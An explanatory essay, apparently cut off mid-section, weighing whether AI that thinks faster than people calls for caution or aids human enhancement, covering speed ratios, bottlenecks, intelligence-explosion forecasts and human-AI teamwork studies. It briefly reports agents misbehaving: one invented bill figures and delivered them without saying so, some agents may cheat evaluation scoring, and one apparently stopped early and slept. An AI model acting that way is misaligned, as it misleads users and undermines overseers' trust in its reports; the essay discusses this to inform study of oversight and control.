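# Is an AI that thinks faster than humans a reason for caution or a tool for human enhancement?

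## What does it mean for a machine to think faster than a person?

Computers have been faster than people at arithmetic since the 1940s. The dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) concerns machines that are faster at thinking more generally, including reading, planning, programming and doing research. Some people conclude that whoever runs such a machine must watch and limit it, because a system that acts in seconds can do its damage before anyone has understood what it is doing. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this danger in 1960. Others see such machines as the best means yet of extending what people can know and do. They argue that a shortage of good thinking is delaying many cures, proofs and inventions, and that holding back machines that could supply it also does harm. Both arguments are most serious for superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in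 his 2014 book of that name as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. But systems already on sale are faster than people at some kinds of work, so part of the dispute can be tested by measurement, and the results depend heavily on what "faster" means.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Thinking faster can mean running a single line of thought more quickly, running many lines at once, or thinking better and so getting further in the same time. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, illustrates this with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

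Bostrom similarly distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, whether or not it is faster at the work they can do. The model for this last kind is the gap between humans and other animals.

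A speed ratio is the number of hours of human thinking or work that a machine does in one hour of clock time, measured along a single line of thought. At a ratio of 10, a machine does a 40-hour week of human work in four hours. Throughput is the total work done per hour by all copies of a system. A thousand copies working at human pace do a thousand hours of work in an hour, but each copy takes as long as a person would to finish its own task.

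Whether a faster mind has an advantage over more minds depends on the job. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching at once would be only slightly faster than one. Extra copies help when a job divides into parts, though they lose time communicating. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, makes the same distinction, noting that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems amount to a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system doesn't divide this way, because each repair exposes a fault that nobody could have seen before. *Superintelligence 5* infers that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything. To the objection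 that groups bring varied knowledge, it replies that one fast mind could try varied approaches in turn.

In principle, a machine that solves a problem beyond human reach is only doing faster what a person could do by hand with enough paper and patience. But a calculation that would take a person a million years is out of reach for every practical purpose, and extra speed doesn't always make up for lower quality of thought. A mouse's brain running at a thousand times its normal speed would still not prove theorems. Bostrom thinks that each form of superintelligence could in time produce the others. If so, they differ in what they can do directly and much less in what they could eventually bring about, and a system that began with only an advantage in speed might gain other advantages.

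### Why clock speed is the wrong measure

The best-known comparison is between neurons and microprocessors. Bostrom puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 hertz, or 200 signals a second, and that of a modern microprocessor at about 2 gigahertz, or 2 billion ticks a second, which is ten million times higher. This does not mean that a machine can think ten million times faster than a person, because neither a signal nor a tick is a thought. Comparing their speeds of thought would require knowing how many signals, and how many ticks, must happen one after another to complete the same piece of thinking.

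Some advocates of caution have tried to allow for this. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues against building superintelligence, assumes that neurons fire a hundred times a second and that a machine needs a thousand transistor operations, in sequence, to do the work of one firing. On those assumptions, machines would still be 10,000 times faster. The estimate concerns what physics permits and does not predict what simulating a neuron in full would take. It also leaves out the computation by which a neuron "decides" whether to fire, though the article expresses doubt that this would need many more than a thousand steps. The argument is a persuasive case that human speed is nowhere near the physical limit. Faster parts would make an emulation, a brain copied neuron by neuron into a computer, think proportionally faster, but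 no system on sale works that way.

The AI now on sale is the language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of measurements from a firm that tests models, lists an output of 62.2 tokens per second for the model of that name, which Anthropic released in September 2026. A chip that ticks 2 billion times a second ticks about 32 million times for each token. Most of the ten-million-fold speed advantage in the parts goes into the enormous amount of arithmetic done for each word.

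People show a similar gap between part and whole. According to Zheng and Meister (2024), a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second even at its usual low firing rate, which is the same rate that *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* estimates for the behaviour of an entire person. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

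### How fast do people think?

Zheng and Meister reached their estimate by asking, for many activities, how many different actions a person could have chosen in a given time, and ignoring variation that makes no difference to the task. An advanced typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the calculation runs:

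2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Slow fingers don't seem to explain these low rates, because speech is hardly faster. A narrator speaking a comfortable 160 words a minute produces about 13 bits per second. Removing movement doesn't raise the rate much either. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it unseen. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying one arrangement among all the possible ones takes 65 bits, so the rate was just under 12 bits per second. Champions at memorising a shuffled pack of cards reach about 18 bits per second, and champions at memorising binary digits reach about 5.

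"Ten" is therefore a round number for a range, and some entries in Zheng and Meister's table are well above it: 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, and 39 for speech across 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) found a lower figure for speech, about 13 bits per second, because an attentive listener can often guess what is coming. It used a language model to estimate how surprising each word in real conversations was, given the words before it.

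A more basic criticism is that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement. The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for this control, which they say carries most of a person's information (Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*). But Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The estimate therefore still applies to the dispute over fast machines, which is about reading, judging and deciding.

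The figure can still mislead as a measure of thought. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes it as the uncertainty about the outcome of a task that a person can remove per second. By that standard, a chess player who ponders for twenty minutes and then moves one bishop has removed very little uncertainty, however good the move. The estimate is more useful as a limit on how quickly a person can absorb a machine's report or give it an order, and Zheng and Meister expect the limit to hold for brain implants too. People also can't make up for their slower pace by thinking many thoughts at once. Markus Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if a person could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and that it is a deep mystery why nobody can.

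### A speed ratio for a current model

Tokens per second can be converted directly, if crudely, to words per minute. By a common rule of thumb, a token of English is about three quarters of a word, so Claude Fable 5.1's 62.2 tokens per second come to 46.7 words per second, or about 2,800 words per minute. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words per minute, a figure Xie and Alanwar cite. Zheng and Meister give rates for narration and typing.

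| Human activity | Words per minute | Speed ratio of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading non-fiction | 238 | about 12 |
| Narrating aloud | 160 | about 17 |
| Expert typing | 120 | about 23 |

The model thus writes about twelve times faster than a person can read. At one bit per character, it produces about 230 bits per second, the unit Zheng and Meister use. The ratio would be lower for a model whose tokens held fewer words, and it also depends on which mode the customer buys. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, lists a fast mode for the related model Claude Opus 5 that runs at roughly 2.5 times its standard 52.8 tokens per second.

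A model that writes quickly can still take a long time to answer, because current models produce long stretches of reasoning first, and the better ones tend to produce more. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, the top-scoring entry in November 2026 took 198 seconds to begin its answer and 41.5 minutes per task. The quickest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* took 0.6 minutes per task. Both per-task times are the number of tokens a model used divided by its output speed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting did better analysis than its predecessor but took over 36 minutes per task, up from 24.

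Timing people and machines on the same work is more informative. Such studies test agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps they choose themselves. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the software tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps, often writing a program in one go and needing to look up less. (METR's better-known "time horizon" measures difficulty. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, and may itself need far less time.) *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared workers and agents on office tasks such as data analysis and design. Agents took 88.3% less time on the tasks that both completed, making them about 8.5 times as fast. *NeuDiff Agent* (2026) reports on an agent that guides scientists through the analysis of crystals with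 neutron beams. With the agent, a 435-minute job took between 86 and 95 minutes, depending on the model, which is nearly five times as fast. That time includes the scientist's own decisions and the wait for other software to run.

These ratios are lower than those for raw text. The crystal study suggests this is because every job has a bottleneck, a step that faster thinking does not shorten. The ratio also varies because the tasks that are hard for a machine are not always the ones that are hard for a person. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate ordinary computer programs, only 11.1% of the tasks that people would find easy were also easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard for them. An agent that never completes a task has no speed ratio on it. Figures based only on tasks that both the person and the machine completed, such as the 8.5, leave out these failures and so overstate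 the machine's advantage.

A fast answer can also be wrong. The agents in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* had success rates 32.5 to 49.5% below those of the human workers. One agent couldn't read the figures on scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Those were 2025 models, and later ones are far more capable, but errors still reduce the time an agent saves. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes and an agent 7. If checking the agent's answer takes 20 minutes, and half the answers are wrong and force the person to start over, the average time is 7 + 20 + 30 = 57 minutes. The agent does the task more than 8 times as fast as the person, but using it saves only 3 minutes on average.

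Slow work by an AI agent is not a reliable sign of care, so an overseer learns little about whether to trust an answer from how long it took. *BIABench* (2026) tested six agents on the analysis of microscope images and similar biological pictures, and found almost no connection between how long an agent spent on a task and how well it did. The runs that failed badly took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 for the good ones.

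### Control, oversight, alignment and enhancement

Control is people's ability to understand, redirect, restrict and stop a system in time for it to matter. A modest example is getting an agent to work for as long as its user wants. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents 222 tasks and asked them to work for periods ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, while Claude Fable 5.1 did so in only 4%. When the requested time for a given task was sixteen times as long, Fable worked 1.9 times as long. Astra did not always work for the whole time, since in 14 of 158 runs that the researchers reviewed it appeared to finish early and then sleep. The experiment also had a cutoff, unknown to the agents, that ended any run at twice the longest period requested for that task. Unlike a request, a cutoff outside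 the agent's reach works without its compliance, and much of the argument about fast machines depends on how many of people's means of control do too.

Oversight means watching and checking in order to exercise control. When METR tests an AI agent, for example, software and staff flag runs in which the agent may have cheated the scoring, and several people examine those runs before the result counts. The thousand or so runs in an evaluation take about a day in theory, but with restarts, repairs and checking, the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

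Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims match those its makers or users intend. The invented bill figures are a small failure of alignment, because the user wanted true numbers and the agent produced something that looked like a finished job. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* suggests that this happens because training rewards an agent for having an output without checking how it got there. Alignment is separate from control, so people may be unable to stop a system whose aims match theirs, or may have firm control over one whose aims do not.

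Human enhancement means raising people's own abilities above their usual level, by tools, training or changes to body and brain. The card memorisers enhance their memory by training. They imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and leaving each card at a spot along the way, and the record holder in 2018 memorised a whole pack in under 13 seconds. Brain implants are the most contested kind of enhancement. Much of what enthusiasts hope for from fast machines is closer to intelligence amplification, in which machines strengthen a person's thinking while the person still directs the work. Amplification can let people do more without thinking any faster, but part of the added ability stays in the machine, and they lose that part if they lose access to it.

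## Would faster thinking bring faster progress?

A machine that thinks quickly can still be slow to change the world, though advocates of caution and enthusiasts both tend to assume otherwise. How far either group is right depends on how much of the work of discovery is thinking, and how long the remaining work takes once the thinking is almost instant.

### From fast thinking to an intelligence explosion

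The classic argument for sudden progress comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected this to produce an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wanted it to happen, and wrote in the paper's first sentence that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

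The conclusion does not follow from the definition alone. It also requires that each improvement not be much harder to find than the last, and that design, rather than making chips or running tests, be what holds machines back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, quantifies the first condition. If AI researchers double the performance of the next generation, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement and the one after it even less, progress speeds up briefly and then fades. It keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles performance, many times over. Based on past gains in software efficiency, Forethought estimates a roughly even chance of an accelerating loop.

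Forethought's main forecast, a century of technological progress in a decade, doesn't depend on that loop. The computing power available for running AI models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the AI research workforce grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4%. Most of this growth is in throughput rather than the speed of any one copy.

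Forethought calculates that total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. A tenfold rise wouldn't be enough, because discoveries get harder as people use up the easy ones, and because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. But even the group's conservative projection has AI research effort growing fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, starting when AI matches the human research workforce.

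In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks they could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei argues that such a system would not transform everything within days, because research can be short of things other than intelligence, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. Cells, animals and people take time to respond in experiments. Particle physics has too little data to choose between its many theories. Even a vastly better mind could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead. Human laws and habits also restrict what people can do, as do the laws of physics. Over time, he expects AI to help researchers get around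 many of these limits, for example by developing test-tube methods that replace animal experiments.

His optimism about biology rests on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He argues that more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them, often on small budgets and years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. Many such discoveries also don't depend on one another, so copies of a model could pursue them at the same time. He is very sceptical that biology could make a hundred years' progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to go right the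 first time.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because part of those 25 years went into experiments that established what the bacterial system does. In hindsight, it is easy to mistake that time for a lack of imagination. Amodei acknowledges that the tenfold figure is a guess, but he trained as a biologist and gives reasons for it that others can check.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

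Most of Amodei's limits are bottlenecks, and simple arithmetic shows how much they matter. Suppose thinking takes up a share p of the time a project needs, and a machine does the thinking k times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so the whole project speeds up by this factor:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If a ten-year project is half thinking and half experiment, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a human cuts the five years of thinking to 18 days, but the project still takes slightly more than five years because the experiments are no faster. Computer designers call this limit Amdahl's law, and *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to science.

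| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up at k = 10 | Speed-up at k = 100 | Limit, however fast the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If thinking is half the work of a project, a machine that thinks 100 times as fast as a person speeds the project up hardly more than one that thinks 10 times as fast. Near the bottom of the table, small differences in the share of thinking greatly change the overall speedup. If one person expects AI to speed up a science fivefold and another expects fiftyfold, they may agree about how fast the machine thinks and disagree only about whether thinking is 80% or 99% of the work.

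The formula describes a single project with a fixed division of labour. Duraisamy points out that this division may change once intelligence passes some threshold, and a good enough theory can make an experiment unnecessary. Copies of a model can also run many projects at once if enough laboratories are available, which produces more results per year although each project takes as long as before.

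As machines get better at their tasks, a laboratory can also spend less on those and more on the tasks only people can do. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this by treating research as a set of tasks, some suited to machines and some only to people, under a fixed budget. A parameter, θ, sets how badly a weak task holds back the rest. Suppose machines can do half the tasks, start out no cheaper than people, and then improve without limit. In Jones's equation, progress at most doubles when bottlenecks are as strict as possible, which matches Amdahl's law, and at most quadruples at a milder setting, θ = −1.

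Each further improvement in the machines also speeds up progress less than the last. In Jones's model, a 1% improvement in the machines raises the rate of progress by 1% times their share of spending. With θ = −1 and half the tasks automated, that share is 50% when machines and people are equally cost-effective. It falls to about 9% once machines are a hundred times more cost-effective, so a 1% improvement adds about 0.09% to the rate of progress.

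The main weakness in Forethought's forecast is how it accounts for slow experiments. It assumes they raise the required growth in research effort tenfold, from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. That assumption holds only if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. If experiments strictly limit progress, a ten-million-fold increase in thinking would bring no more progress than a thousandfold one.

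Forethought replies that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth even if medicine did not advance. The forecast could then be correct without progress in every field, but a patient waiting for a cancer drug gains nothing from a century of progress in computer science. Forethought's better reply is that if experiments are scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to designing the most useful ones.

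### How much time would better-chosen experiments save?

In November 2026 Hendrik Luuk, of the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, published a simulation that bears on that reply. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, he set out to test the idea of a fast takeoff, which Bostrom defined as one that takes minutes, hours or days.

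The simulated searcher faces 100 hypotheses that might prove useful and, in the harder settings, another 900 that never will. It can test some hypotheses only after confirming others, just as researchers must find a protein before they can design a drug to block it. At each step it tests one hypothesis. Luuk defines intelligence as the probability, β, of picking the best hypothesis available instead of one at random. An ordinary searcher has a β of 0.1, a superintelligent one 0.9 and an ideal one 1. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one, regardless of the searcher's intelligence. Luuk ran six settings with five levels of intelligence, 100 times each, and recorded how long each searcher took to make every useful discovery within its reach.

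The gain from intelligence has a ceiling that follows from the set-up. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses is useful, each pick succeeds with this probability:

β + (1 − β) × r

When useful hypotheses are very rare, r is close to zero and the probability is close to β. The superintelligent searcher can then be at most 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as fast as the ordinary one, and the ideal searcher at most 10 times. In the simulations, the superintelligent searcher was between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast. Its advantage was smallest when most of the knowledge was already in place and Luuk had added no useless hypotheses, because even a searcher that chooses poorly wastes little time there.

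| Searcher | Time needed, digital setting | Time needed, physical setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (β = 0.1) | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | 10.5 | 979 |
| Ideal (β = 1) | 9.4 | 902 |

The ideal searcher needs 902 units of time in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one. Even the ordinary searcher in the digital setting finishes about ten times sooner than the ideal searcher in the physical one. If each physical test took a month, the ordinary searcher would need more than seven years and the ideal one nine months. That speedup would be a huge improvement for medicine, but it falls far short of a takeoff in days. Luuk also simulated compulsory approvals at key steps, which lengthened the smarter searchers' times by a larger proportion.

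This model assumes that every searcher chooses hypotheses instantly, so it measures the benefit of better judgement rather than faster thinking. Faster thinking could still help in slow fields if a machine used the extra thinking time to choose better hypotheses, which is what Forethought has in mind.

The physical floor is less certain than the results make it look, because Luuk imposed it by fixing the time per test, which he calls the model's strongest structural commitment. The simulation leaves out the possibility that a new instrument might make all later tests faster. The ceiling of nine depends just as much on setting the ordinary searcher's β at 0.1. Against a searcher with a β of 0.009, the ceiling is 100, and the measured advantage in the physical setting was about 55. Nobody knows which value describes human scientists.

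### From a discovery to its use

A discovery changes little until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of their case for gradual change on this point. They distinguish three steps, each with its own speed limit: inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electrification made no visible difference to productivity statistics. Factories gained little from electric power until their owners redesigned them around production lines and reorganised work, hiring and training to match.

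AI use shows a similar gap. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now old, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that learning from experience is slow wherever mistakes are costly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which supplied better data. But that took more than two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of driving. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow learning wherever knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug testing to economic policy. They doubt societies will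 let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly, and don't think societies should.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's effects would be gradual even if its capabilities continued to advance rapidly. They also reject Good's route to superintelligence, arguing that a machine can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design.

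That argument is persuasive for hospitals, factories and courts, but less so for an AI company that uses its own models to build better ones, since no customers need to change their habits and no regulator has to approve each experiment. The comparison with electricity is also weak in one respect, because a capable AI agent could help a factory owner plan the new layout and write the software for it, which a dynamo couldn't do. This might save years, though the owner would still have to raise the money and rebuild the factory.

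### Mathematics, medicine and AI research

Mathematics is the science closest to pure thought. A proof needs no laboratory, and software such as Lean can check one that is written in a suitable form. In April 2026 AI was already saving mathematicians a great deal of time. One mathematician said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that his team had matched earlier results within a day or two in many fields where its members weren't experts. But the mathematician Terence Tao described the models' record as scattered successes among many unreported failures, and thought they were best at picking easy problems from long lists.

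That year, an internal OpenAI model solved a much harder problem. It disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, and notable ones called the result an outstanding achievement. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the model did this during a routine evaluation, and it was the first time AI had by itself solved a prominent open problem central to a branch of mathematics.

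This success shows that the models can do more than pick out easy problems. But we can't tell from one success how often such attempts fail, which was half of Tao's point.

Proving theorems faster doesn't always lead to practical consequences sooner. As Luuk points out, a theorem doesn't give anyone control over the physical world until someone builds it into a working system. A result about the distances between points may never lead to a product, even if a machine finds it quickly.

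In medicine, far more of the time goes to waiting for results. According to Luuk, making a candidate drug takes days to weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. AI has already sped up some of the work that comes before these steps. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and Forethought estimates that doing something comparable by experiment would have taken millions of researcher-years. But a faster model can't shorten the time it takes to see how patients respond to a drug.

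Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because many of the drugs tested barely work, and measuring a small benefit takes a huge study. He is right that stronger effects need smaller studies, since doubling the size of an effect cuts the number of patients needed to detect it to about a quarter. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 won approval in nine months, and he thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for a drug that works really well. But a stronger effect reduces the number of patients needed more reliably than it reduces the time each one must be followed. A trial of a drug against ageing could take decades unless researchers found an early sign in the body that reliably predicted the result, and Amodei considers finding one a priority.

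AI research depends on experiments more than mathematics does, but less than medicine. Its experiments run on computers, but large ones can take weeks and tie up expensive chips. Forethought reports that by early 2025 the best systems matched experts on machine-learning problems with a time limit of up to about four hours. Those problems were self-contained and gave quick feedback. In their daily work, researchers must also choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. Models have improved greatly since then, but a better model doesn't by itself make experiments run faster.

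Success at such tasks doesn't translate directly into faster research. If agents took over half of a researcher's work, the researcher would be at most twice as fast by the formula above, and time spent checking the agents' answers would reduce the gain. But agents can also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for, which the calculation leaves out.

Good's argument depends on machines being able to make the discoveries that improve machines. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to this, and that more fundamental research problems stood in the way than they had realised. The later disproof of Erdős's conjecture weakens their case, since some mathematicians took it to show that AI can have original ideas. But a new training method is harder to check than a proof, because someone has to train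 models with it and see how well they do, which takes time and computing power.

Choosing experiments well is a different skill, represented by β in Luuk's simulation. Where computing power is the bottleneck, it helps more than faster typing or coding. If Luuk's model is a fair guide, the gain from better choices will level off once few experiments are wasted. After that, an explosion could continue only if the machines also found ways to make the experiments themselves run faster or use fewer resources.

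Faster thinking helps most where a computer can test an idea and nobody has to build anything or wait for a patient to recover. This is true of mathematics and much of software, but also of some kinds of attack. Luuk's examples are exploiting software flaws, manipulating financial systems and breaking into networks. Most of the medical benefits that enthusiasts hope for would take longer, so a fast AI could break into a hospital's computers years before it could bring a new drug to the hospital's patients. Any harm that requires laboratory work, such as making a new pathogen, would also be slower.

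## Do people become more capable by working with a faster machine?

A drug that a machine discovers would help patients even if no doctor or chemist learned anything from it. People who call fast AI a means of human enhancement make the further claim that its users become more capable themselves. Working with AI can change what people achieve in three ways, and it is easy to measure one and draw conclusions about another.

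Assisted performance is how well people do with the machine, and retained ability is what they can still do without it. Replacement means that the machine does at least as well without the person. A student who hands in perfect homework from a chatbot and then fails the exam has high assisted performance but little retained ability, and the chatbot has replaced the student on the homework.

Strictly speaking, a machine enhances people only if they keep the added ability when they work without it. If they perform better only with its help but still direct the work, that is intelligence amplification. University grades show how easily the two can be confused. The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades and the effect points to outsourced work* describes Igor Chirikov's study of 319 courses, which linked a 13-point rise in the share of A grades to courses with more writing and coding, the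 work AI does best. The rise came from homework rather than exams.

### What Go and chess players learned

Board games provide the clearest evidence that people can learn from a machine that is much better than they are. Professional Go players leave a full record of their moves, and they play their matches without computer help, so the record shows what ability they have retained.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to compare a player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat a world champion in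 2016 and other superhuman programs followed in 2017.

Players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' favourite moves. About 40% of human moves matched the program's choice, but the other 60% improved too. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, although by move 21 almost no game still matched any recorded sequence. Players also responded better just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would not have helped.

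They also became better at playing new moves. Before the AI programs, a move that made a game differ from every earlier game on record scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than a familiar move. Afterwards, familiar moves scored 0.60 points higher than before and new ones 1.11 points higher, which reduced the gap to 0.09.

This before-and-after comparison has no control group of professionals without access to AI, though it is hard to think of another reason for such a long plateau to end when it did. It covers only the first 60 moves of each game and uses an AI program to judge play that similar programs had influenced. The players could also return to their programs after every match, so nobody knows how long the improvement would last without the programs.

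Go players had to work out for themselves what the machines were doing. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract a machine's knowledge and teach it to people. They looked for patterns in the numbers that the game-playing program AlphaZero uses to represent chess positions. They kept a pattern only if another AI could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's answers and tried new puzzles on the same patterns.

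All four players improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points, but the percentages make the gains look larger than they were. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the study, describes four puzzles per concept and three or four concepts per player at each stage. Each player therefore had 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, and the gains amount to between one and five more puzzles solved.

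| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 1 |

There were so few puzzles that some of the improvement could be luck or an easier second set, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's answers. The players' comments are better evidence. In one position, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The pawn move creates a weakness that makes it worth giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move, but after seeing the answer, could explain why the provocation worked. So people can understand at least some of what AlphaZero discovered. The study doesn't show how much is beyond them, because the researchers had discarded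 the concepts that seemed hard to teach.

### When a person makes the result worse

Most people who use AI at work have it available while they work, so how well they perform with it matters more to them than how well they perform alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

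The effect of combining people with AI depended largely on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered the result by 0.54. One set of experiments, using the same design for different tasks, produced both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%.

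Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, so a person who judged poorly could overrule a better AI. Most of the experiments asked people to choose between fixed options. In the few where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the gain could have been due to chance.

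Those experiments mostly predate today's AI, and newer ones have not reversed the result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated successor from the same research group, estimates that people with AI outperform people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, based on 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The rest, more than nine in ten, can show that AI helped people, but they can't show whether the combination did better than the AI would have done by itself.

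Part of the loss may come from the way researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the machine. Combinations did somewhat better in studies that told people whether their answers had been right. When the AI explained its advice, the combination tended to beat both the person and the AI alone if people also got this feedback, and to fall short if they didn't. The studies differ in other ways too, so these results suggest that feedback helps but don't establish it.

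*From model failure to system harm* reports that in a randomised study of 457 clinicians, systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from this effect.

As AI improves, more tasks will be like the hotel reviews, where the machine did better without the person. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against keeping a human "ceremonially" in the loop in such cases. Checking every answer also uses much of the time the machine saves. There may still be good reasons to keep a person involved, such as the power to stop the machine, but the person would no longer improve the results.

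### What students keep

When a machine does part of a student's work, the student gets less practice. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested the effect on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Some classes practised mathematics with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and some with no AI. All the students then took a test without AI.

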